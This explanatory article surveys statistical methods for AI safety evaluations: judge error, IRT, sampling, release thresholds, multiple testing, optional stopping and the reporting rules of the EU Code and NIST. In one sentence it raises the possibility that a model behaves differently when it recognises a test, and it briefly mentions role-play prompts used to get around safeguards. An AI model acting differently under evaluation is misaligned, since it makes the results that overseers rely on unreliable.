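Prompts can be redundant without sharing a template. Psychologists use item response theory to find out which exam questions distinguish between candidates, and the same method works for language models. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model gives the desired response to an item is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information an item provides about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), which is close to zero if the model is almost certain to pass or fail.

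In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted this formula to the results of up to 192 models on eight safety suites with 5,255 items. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation in the models' abilities across the suites. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two suites of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Another suite of the same kind would probably add many items but little new information about how models differ.

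About ten items, each chosen based on the model's previous answers, were enough to estimate scores on several suites. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a suite of harmless requests, the error was 18 to 34% lower than with ten random items. The advantage faded quickly as the number of items grew, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight suites.

Short tests suit rough comparisons between very different models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' fixed tests of 25 items had typical errors of about 4 to 7 percentage points, so they could not detect a rise of 0.15 points. An item that every model passes does not help rank models, but it still counts towards an upper bound on the violation rate. The bound then applies to prompts that easy, and a developer could tighten it as much as they liked by adding more such items.

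### One fixed suite or all similar questions

Suppose a developer gives two models the same 100,000 prompts, and each model's answer to a given prompt never changes. If one model has 2,000 violations and the other has 2,150, the second is worse on this suite by exactly 150 violations. That difference has no sampling error, so it needs no significance test. A p-value is useful only for a claim about other prompts like these.

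Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to them. A violation rate can also describe either the fixed set or the wider population, and most safety claims concern the wider population.

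The usual standard error is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes the variation from which questions were chosen for the suite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

Many developers make the opposite mistake of running the same questions several times and using the variation in score between runs as the error bar for a general claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. If their answers never change, the scores don't vary between runs. But a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about five, so the gap of two is weak evidence that either model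 is better.

Wang measured variation in more than 100,000 pairs of models. When both models in a pair answered the same questions, variation between repeated answers to a question usually exceeded variation from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers is therefore often worthwhile.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalyses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computer tasks. The benchmark's published uncertainty intervals account only for variation between reruns, and they overlap for all but 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and the software that connects each model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

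To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest version, the probability that model j answers question i correctly satisfies

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_j + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \sigma_b^2)$$

Here θ_j is the model's ability and b_i is how easy the question is. The approach is called "mixed" because it combines a fixed value for each model with a random draw for each question. The estimate of generalized accuracy averages over all the questions the distribution of b could produce, including those nobody wrote. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and got narrower intervals from this approach than from simple averages.

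Evaluators can also use a mixed model to decide how to divide a testing budget between new questions and repeated answers to existing ones. NIST's summary compares two tasks on which a set of AI models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. Adding questions would therefore help more on the first task, while collecting repeated answers would help more on the second.

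The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that question difficulty follows a bell curve. This may be reasonable for an exam but is doubtful for rare harms, where a model may refuse nearly every prompt and reliably fail on a handful. Neither definition of accuracy accounts for how people use the model, since even the wider population contains only questions similar to those in the suite.

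### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss real violations and flag harmless responses. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves alone. For a true violation rate p, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1-p)$$

The judge's false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. In the next table, the two models are equally safe, and the judge catches 90% of violations from each. The only difference is that the judge wrongly flags 0.50% of the old model's harmless responses and 0.65% of the new model's.

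| In 100,000 responses | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 1.68% | 1.68% |
| Real violations flagged | 1,508 | 1,508 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 492 | 639 |
| Measured violation rate | 2.00% | 2.15% |

False alarms account for 147 of the 150 extra violations in the two-model example. This could happen if the new model explained its refusals at greater length and mentioned the dangerous topic more often. With a million prompts per model, z would be about 7, and the developer would be almost certain of a difference that doesn't exist.

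Sensitivity has a smaller effect here because harmless responses outnumber violations by almost 60 to 1. Sensitivity would have to differ by about nine percentage points between the models to create the same gap. A drop in sensitivity can still hide a real increase in violations. If the new model phrased its harmful answers in an unfamiliar way and the judge caught 81% of them instead of 90%, the true violation rate could rise by a ninth without any increase in the number of real violations flagged.

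If a judge's error rates are the same before and after a change to a model, the measured difference in violation rates is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Kaplan argues that the judge's errors cancel in this case, but only the constant part does. A judge that catches half of all violations and has few false positives would shrink a real rise of 0.2 points to about 0.1. The developer should shrink any equivalence margin by the same factor, because otherwise a poor judge will make the test easier to pass.

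The errors are unlikely to cancel if the judge changes. Zhang and Yang compared three open-weight judges with their next versions by having both score the same machine-learning research proposals. One new judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. Another gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each one. No adjustment to its scores could recover the lost distinctions. That judge still distinguished between items when it reviewed code, so a developer would have to check a new safety judge on safety responses. The simplest precaution is to have one version of the judge score both models.

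Even equally plausible judges disagree. Messing treats the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions as sources of variance. Leaving out the interactions, the variance of an average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}$$

for N items, M judges and V wordings. More items reduce only the first term. In a test on 141 responses to AILuminate's demonstration prompts, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Messing calculates that going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

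Messing also simulated the effect on confidence intervals with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. The intervals were meant to contain the average verdict of three judges under five wordings. With one judge and one wording, 95% intervals worked reasonably well for 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained that average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the verdict of a single judge.

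Three judges are too few to reliably estimate how much judges vary, so the percentages for AILuminate are rough. Messing's analysis also leaves out the possibility that a judge is harsher on one model than on another. This is the error in the table above, and it matters most in a comparison. Averaging several judges doesn't remove a bias they share.

### Correcting the judge's errors

In the two-model example, people could review all 4,150 flagged responses and remove the false alarms. This would probably be the best use of their time, but it would not find the violations the judge missed. With the error rates in the table, only about 17 of every 10,000 unflagged responses would be real violations.

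Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test for the claim that a model's true failure rate is below a limit L. People label a small random set of responses, which the developer uses to estimate the judge's sensitivity (Se) and false-positive rate (FPR). The limit on the measured scale is L′ = FPR + (Se − FPR) × L. At a significance level of 0.05, the developer can make the claim if the measured rate is below

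$$L' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{L'(1-L')}{n_J} + \frac{L^2\,Se(1-Se)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-L)^2\,FPR(1-FPR)}{n_0}}$$

where n_J is the number of responses that the judge scored, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of violations and harmless responses in the human-labelled set. Only the first term under the root shrinks when the judge scores more responses.

Suppose the developer wants to show that the old model's true rate is below 2%. With the judge's error rates from the table, L′ is 2.29%. If the developer knew those error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 2.21%, and the old model would pass with its measured rate of 2.00%. If the developer had to estimate them from 1,000 human labels, about 17 of them violations, the cut-off would fall to about 1.85% and the old model would fail. An unlimited number of judge-scored responses would raise the cut-off only to 1.86%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from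 not knowing the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap". Their main illustration uses a failure limit of 25%. The loss is relatively greater for rare harms because a random set of labels contains so few violations.

Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct route. In its basic form, it adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the labelled responses to the judge's average on all of them:

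$$\text{estimate} = \overline{\text{judge}}_{\text{all}} + \overline{(\text{human} - \text{judge})}_{\text{labelled}}$$

The error in the second average depends only on the number of human labels. With 1,000 labels per model, the correction to the difference in the two-model example would have a standard error of about 0.38 points, more than twice the difference. Reducing that to 0.064 points, the standard error from sampling prompts, would take about 36,000 labels per model.

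*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which tests on uncorrected judge scores produced too many false positives. High agreement between the judge and people, which researchers often cite to defend such tests, did not remove this risk. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". For yes-or-no scores and Cohen's kappa, a common measure that allows for chance agreement, the risk never disappeared entirely.

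With the error rates in the table for the two-model example, the judge would agree with a perfect human rater on more than 99% of each model's responses, and kappa would be about 0.8 for both. Good agreement is not enough, because it measures how often the judge is wrong without showing whether the mistakes fall equally on the two models.

Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies prediction-powered corrections to nine common tests and is mainly meant for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. It requires at least 15 human labels, which is far too few for rare harms. At a violation rate of 2%, 15 randomly chosen items would include no violations about three times in four.

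### Test prompts and real requests

Even with independent prompts and a perfect judge, a suite measures behaviour only on its own mix of prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but about 0.06 against the real queries.

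Some difference is expected, because the real queries came from ordinary use and these suites are meant to imitate attacks. Kaur accepts that the suites' prompts could still resemble what real attackers send, and knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check. But the comparison does show that a violation rate on AdvBench or HarmBench is not an estimate of the rate in everyday conversations.

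The mix of prompts can even reverse a comparison. In the two-model example, this could happen if half the prompts are plain requests and half use role-play to get around the models' safeguards, while only 5% of real requests use role-play.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Role-play requests | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Suite (half of each) | 2.00% | 2.15% |
| Real use (5% role-play) | 1.10% | 0.94% |

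The new model is worse on the suite but better in real use. More prompts in the same proportions would only strengthen the evidence that it is worse. If the developer knows the real proportions, it can weight the two categories accordingly, as in the last row. Weighting can't correct for a kind of request that the suite leaves out. Messing gives the example of a test for toxic language that omits coded hate speech, so its results are precise but incomplete.

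In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error in a sample average, whether or not anyone drew the sample at random:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample. In a pool of five million prompts with a violation rate of 2%, a correlation of 0.0015 would shift the rate measured on 100,000 prompts by about 0.15 points. In Meng's example of polling for the 2016 US presidential election, a correlation of −0.005 would make a sample of 2.3 million voters no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

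If the staff keep choosing prompts in the same way as the suite grows, the error stays the same while the standard error shrinks and ρ grows. The next table assumes that the choice of prompts shifts one model's measured rate by 0.15 percentage points, to 2.00%.

| Prompts | Standard error (points) | 95% intervals that contain the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 81% |
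| 100,000 | 0.044 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | Practically none |

When an estimate is biased, the confidence interval from a small suite is usually still wide enough to contain the true rate. On a large suite, the same bias matters far more than sampling error, and halving it would improve the estimate more than adding any number of prompts. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results don't show how it behaves in real use, however many items the suite has.

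## Setting error rates and reporting results

Even with independent prompts, a perfect judge and a representative suite, a developer will sometimes release a model that is worse than it looked, or hold back one that was fine. More data makes both mistakes rarer, but someone still has to decide how often each may happen. The main proposals are a fixed significance level, estimation without tests, hierarchical Bayesian models and rules based on the consequences of errors.

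### Fixed levels, intervals and hierarchical models

The most familiar approach is to fix the significance level, usually at 0.05, and report a confidence interval beside the test result. In the two-model example, the developer would report a significant rise of 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from 0.025 to 0.275. Nobody has to agree on a prior or on how serious a mistake would be, and outsiders can check the result from the counts. But because the level doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be, a developer who uses 0.05 for both rude answers and weapons advice accepts the same risk of a false positive for both.

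Other researchers would rather report estimates than test results. Arawjo's evalstats software puts intervals and effect sizes first, and includes p-values largely because many journals and researchers expect them. Readers with different margins can use the same interval. In the example, someone who would tolerate a rise of 0.3 points and someone who would tolerate only 0.02 can both draw a conclusion from it. But a release is a yes-or-no decision, and unless the developer declares in advance which intervals would prevent a release, nobody can work out how often the procedure leads to the wrong decision.

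Informal rules tend to fill that gap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a Bayesian framework for evaluating language models, recommends declaring a difference only when the two models' intervals do not overlap. In the example, the 95% intervals run from 1.91% to 2.09% for the old model and from 2.06% to 2.24% for the new one. Because they overlap, the developer would declare no difference, despite a p-value of 0.019. When the two models' standard errors are equal, the intervals separate only if the difference is at least 2.77 times its standard error, which corresponds to a significance level of about 0.006. That threshold is reasonable for a claim of improvement, but when checking whether an upgrade did harm, it cuts the chance of detecting a true rise of 0.15 percentage points from 65% to 34%. An interval for the difference itself, which Arawjo recommends, avoids this problem.

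Hierarchical models are meant for suites with more structure, such as many responses to each task and many tasks in each category. The UK AI Security Institute's version is a framework called HiBayES (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*). As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe it, HiBayES fits all the levels together and gives a full posterior distribution for each quantity. It also uses partial pooling, which moves the estimate for each category towards the average of all categories. In the simplest case, with normal distributions, the estimated rise in category c is

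$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_c^2}\,(d_c - \mu)$$

where d_c is the observed rise in that category, SE_c is its standard error, μ is the average rise, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rises across categories.

Suppose the 100,000 prompts in the example fall evenly into 20 harm categories, each with a violation rate near 2%. With 5,000 prompts per model in each category, the standard error of the observed rise is about 0.29 points. If the true rises have a standard deviation of 0.2 points around an average of 0.15, the estimated true rise for a category with an observed rise of 1 point is about 0.43 points. This lower estimate is sensible when the categories are alike, because the largest of 20 observed rises is probably due in part to chance.

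Pooling is dangerous when one category differs from the rest. If retraining had damaged only the model's refusals of weapons requests, and the true rise there was one point, pooling would hide more than half of it. A developer can keep the most severe categories out of the pool, or at least publish the unpooled figures as well.

The more general objection to hierarchical models is that readers have to trust choices they may be unable to check. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to statistical methods, asks researchers who use Bayesian methods to state their model and priors clearly and, in most cases, to justify them. HiBayES uses non-informative priors, which leave less room for manipulation but also exclude anything the developer knows from earlier models. Even a good posterior distribution does not determine whether to release the AI model.

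### Weighing the cost of each mistake

Kaur derives a release rule from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C_R be the cost of releasing a model with an elevated risk, and C_D the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. The expected cost of releasing is the first cost times the probability that the risk is elevated, and the expected cost of waiting is the second times the probability that it is acceptable. Releasing is no worse than waiting if

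$$P(\text{elevated} \mid \text{data})\;C_R \;\le\; P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{data})\;C_D$$

Write L for C_R/C_D, the cost of a wrong release relative to that of a needless delay. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{P(\text{elevated} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{data})} \;\le\; \frac{1}{L}$$

So the developer should release only if the posterior odds of elevated risk are at most 1/L. If the prior odds are O₀, the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(L·O₀). With even prior odds and L = 100, the result must lower the odds of elevated risk at least a hundredfold, to a probability of at most 1 in 101.

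The next table shows how many items, all without a violation, this rule requires if the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%.

| Prior odds of elevated risk | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | None | None | 4,600 |
| 1 to 10 | None | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| Even | 4,600 | 9,200 | 13,800 |
| 10 to 1 | 9,200 | 13,800 | 18,400 |

Making a wrong release ten times as bad adds only 4,600 items, because the number of items depends on the logarithm of L. Making both violation rates ten times smaller multiplies every item count by about ten. If a regulator and a developer disagree tenfold about L, the difference may therefore matter less than they think, and they should probably spend more time on which violation rate is unacceptable.

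The rule also still requires a margin. With L = 100 and even prior odds, the developer in the two-model example could release the new model if "elevated risk" meant a rise of 0.4 points, because the data favour no rise over a 0.4-point rise by about 140 to 1. If it meant a rise of 0.3 points, the developer would have to wait, because the data would favour neither hypothesis.

L is a judgement about other people's losses as well as the developer's. Suppose a delay costs the developer $10 million, and a wrong release does $1 billion of damage, of which the developer pays $50 million. L is then 100 for society but only 5 for the developer. This is a good reason for a regulator to set L, as one does in Kaur's example of L = 100.

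Deciding who should set the prior is harder. The developer knows most about the model but also gains most from a low figure, and the "None" entries in the table show that a low enough prior removes the need for any evidence. A developer who starts at 100 to 1 against elevated risk, for example, can release at L = 100 without testing anything. One answer is to require even odds unless the developer publishes evidence for better ones. Another is to use a range of priors, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do, and require a result that would satisfy the most pessimistic. In either case the report should give both L and the prior odds. A reader who learns only that the evidence had to shift the odds a hundredfold can't tell whether the developer assumed even odds with L = 100 or odds of 10 to 1 against elevated risk with L = 1,000.

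Critics can fairly object that nobody knows the loss from a catastrophe to within a factor of ten, let alone the loss from a delay. The rule also allows only two choices, whereas a developer can often release a model to a small group first or put a filter in front of it. Comparing the expected loss of each option would extend the rule to more choices, but it would require more numbers that people will dispute. Using a fixed level of 0.05 avoids the dispute only because it leaves the losses unstated.

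### Testing many categories

Safety suites usually cover many kinds of harm, and developers want a result for each. Suppose a developer compares two models on a suite of 100 categories, with 5,000 prompts per model in each, and the models are equally safe in every category. If the developer tests each category at the 0.05 level, the expected number of false alarms is five. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 99%.

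The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 categories and a significance level of 0.05, each category is tested at 0.0005, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. But if the violation rate in one category really rises from 2% to 3%, the corrected test has only a 39% chance of detecting it, compared with 89% for the uncorrected test. The correction thus favors the developer, because real increases in violations are more likely to go undetected. It can also be stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for dependence between tests. Arawjo points out that comparisons between models that answered the same items are strongly dependent.

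A milder correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. For warnings about harm, retesting seems better than either correction. The developer can flag categories at the ordinary significance level and then retest each flagged category on 5,000 new prompts per model. In the example, this adds about 60,000 responses to the original million. About 0.25 false alarms remain on average, and the chance of detecting the real rise in both rounds is 80%.

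A developer who wants to claim that the new model is non-inferior in every one of 20 categories has to pass 20 tests, but doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. If the claim is false, at least one category is worse by the margin or more, and that category's own test would wrongly pass at most 5% of the time. However, requiring every test to pass can leave the overall claim with low power. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

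For an 80% chance that all 20 categories pass, each test needs about 98.9% power, which takes 2.5 times as many items as 80% power. With a margin of 0.5 points, a violation rate of 2% and no true difference, each model needs about 24,000 prompts per category, or 485,000 overall. Developers will be tempted to report only the categories that passed, but this requires a correction for multiple testing, because if all 20 categories were worse by exactly the margin, at least one would pass by luck 64% of the time.

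### Looking at the results more than once

An evaluation of a language model can run for days, and staff can check the results at any point. If they test after each fifth of the prompts and stop at the first p-value of 0.05 or less, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% expected from five independent tests because later tests reuse the earlier data. The rate is about 25% with 20 tests and approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

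The extra errors are false alarms when the test is for harm, but errors are more serious when the developer is trying to show safety. Suppose the developer plans to claim a violation rate below 0.1% if 2,995 items produce no violations. A model with a rate of exactly 0.1% would pass this test 5% of the time. If one violation turns up, the developer extends the run to about 4,740 items, where a single violation gives the same 95% upper bound. Each bound is correct for a run of fixed length, but with the option to extend, the model at 0.1% passes 7.6% of the time. Further extensions would make it still more likely to pass.

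Testing several versions of a model and picking the best is another form of repeated looks at the data. If ten versions all have a true violation rate of 2% and the developer tests each on 10,000 prompts, the lowest measured rate will be about 1.78% on average. Only a fresh set of prompts gives an unbiased estimate for the version the developer picked.

When medical statisticians plan several looks at the data, they use a significance level below 0.05 at each one. For five equally spaced looks, a level of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Other schemes use very strict levels early on and a level close to 0.05 at the last look. All of them require the developer to stick to a schedule, or at least to a rule for how much of the error rate to use as the data arrive.

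Some methods remain valid whenever the developer stops. The basic idea is to keep a running likelihood ratio between an alternative and the null, multiplying in a new factor after each item. If the null is true, the average of that factor is

$$\sum_x P_0(x)\,\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} = 1$$

where x runs over the possible results for the item, and P₀ and P₁ are their probabilities under the null and the alternative. The ratio therefore has no tendency to grow, however long the run. A theorem known as Ville's inequality turns this into an error rate, because the chance that such a ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A developer can check after every response and stop as soon as it does.

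This freedom makes a difference harder to detect. A Bayes factor against a point null can serve as the ratio if the developer fixes the prior in advance. With the half-point prior, the data in the two-model example favour a difference by only 1.9 to 1, far short of 20. To reach that threshold at 100,000 prompts per model, the observed rise would have to be about 0.205 points, compared with 0.125 points for an ordinary test with a single look.

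Kaur's cost-based threshold fits this approach well, although the paper does not make the connection. If the null hypothesis is the elevated violation rate, the chance under the null that the evidence ever favours the acceptable rate by 100 to 1 is at most 1%. With an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, reaching 100 to 1 takes about 9,200 clean items, twice the 4,603 that a fixed plan needs for the same error rate. But a single violation ends the fixed plan, while here it only doubles the odds of elevated risk, and another 1,386 clean items would offset that.

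Many Bayesians consider all this unnecessary, because the posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on why the developer stopped. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies Bayesian optimal stopping, which weighs the cost of more data against its expected value, to language-model evaluations. *Don't Pass@k* uses a simpler rule and keeps sampling until the intervals reach a width set in advance. This is much less open to abuse than stopping at a favourable result, but it is still slightly biased for rare harms, because a run that happens to have few violations has a narrower interval and ends sooner.

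The Bayesian argument is sound for someone who accepts the prior. A regulator who doubts the developer's prior has good reason to insist on a limit that holds no matter when the developer stops testing. For instance, a developer using a wide default prior could stop when the evidence for equal rates happened to peak.

### What official documents require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed official requirements. The European Commission released it in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest statement at the time of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's text, requires model evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which includes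 internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

The glossary mentions large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power, but only as examples of how a developer may demonstrate internal validity. The Code sets no minimum sample size, significance level or numerical margin. Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and must add a "safety margin" to them to allow for uncertainty in the assessment.

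Developers also send the EU's AI Office a report with all the relevant evaluation results, an explanation of how they scored them, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five examples are enough to show what the test looked like but too few to check the judge, since five random responses from a model with a 2% violation rate will include no violation 90% of the time. The AI Office may ask for more examples.

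One provision of the Code resembles a non-inferiority test. A developer can skip the independent external evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model's score on every lightweight capability benchmark must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".

The phrase "margin of error" has two readings, and they create opposite incentives. If it means sampling error, a small benchmark helps the developer. With 200 questions and scores near 50%, the 95% margin of error for a difference is about 10 points, so a model could score 9 points higher and still qualify. If it means that any true increase must be negligible, the developer needs a non-inferiority test. With a margin of one point and separate questions for each model, that test takes about 31,000 questions per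 model, which is too many for a lightweight benchmark. The second reading fits the Code better, because the Code also requires developers to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The AI Office could settle the question by publishing a numerical margin.

In the United States, NIST released an initial public draft of its voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have issued a final version. The guidance runs from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, gives a useful account of its statistical guidance. The NIST draft covers two sources of random variation, the choice of test items and the randomness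 in a model's answers, and warns that the analysis may leave out others, such as the format of the prompt. It recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and suggests that they consider publishing item-level results. It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further. They would run every task several times (five in their own study of 14 models) and report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as the average. Repeated runs matter for safety because two models with the same 2% violation rate can fail in very different ways. One might always fail on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, while the other fails 2% of the time on every prompt. One response per prompt isn't enough to distinguish them. The developer can find and fix the first model's failures, but anyone who sends the second model a forbidden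 request 100 times has an 87% chance of getting an answer.

International guidance specifies even less. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network of government AI bodies, excludes both the interpretation of results and red-team testing from its scope. The excluded testing includes automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, which produce most of the violation rates in safety reports. Arawjo complains that official calls for better statistics often don't recommend methods, so practitioners have to choose their own.

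### What developers publish, and a fuller report

Kaur audited nine public disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and found only one endpoint with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. This roughly indicates how far developers have been from any of these standards. The one endpoint must be the Claude 2 result, since that model card is among the nine and gives both numbers.

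Kaur calls the review preliminary. It covers documents from 2023 to May 2025, the newest being Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so its count doesn't describe the system cards of late 2026. Academic papers have done little better. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and harm category before using a result in a safety argument. The basic fields are the unit of analysis, the exact number of trials and violations, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within families of prompts, and an upper bound on the violation rate. Other fields cover the smallest detectable effect (chosen in advance), the power to detect it, and the threshold for release, together with the L and prior odds behind that threshold.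 The developer must also state the strongest claim that the design supports. For 520 clean items and a harm that might occur once in 10,000 responses, that claim is only the upper bound on the violation rate.

Developers already hold the counts that the template requires, so it is hard to excuse leaving them out of public reports. But the template also has fields for how often the testing procedure would elicit harm from an acceptable model and how much the test prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur writes that no field requires data a laboratory doesn't already hold, but developers may have no good way to measure either of these. A developer who had to complete all 22 fields might reasonably give up, so regulators would do better to require the counts first.

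The template also has no fields for the judge's error rates, the number of looks at the data or the number of categories tested. The next table adds these and adapts the template to the two-model example.

| Field | Entry for the two-model example |
|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One response per prompt, with a separate random draw for each model |
| Violations | 2,000 in 100,000 (old) and 2,150 in 100,000 (new) |
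| Difference | 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from 0.025 to 0.275 |
| Interval if the design effect were 4 | −0.10 to 0.40 points |
| Smallest rise detectable with 80% power | 0.18 points |
| Margin | Its size, the reason for it and the date the developer fixed it |
| Judge | Version, error rates on each model's responses, and number of human labels |
| Looks and categories | One look at the data and one overall comparison |

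A developer could fill in most of these rows from records it already has, and readers could then apply whichever inference standard they prefer. The margin and the number of looks are harder to verify, because only the developer knows what it decided before it saw the results. Kaur therefore also recommends publicly registering the harm categories, target rates and decision criteria in advance. Before the test runs, while the developer can still add prompts or change the plan, independent evaluators would judge whether the design can support the claim.
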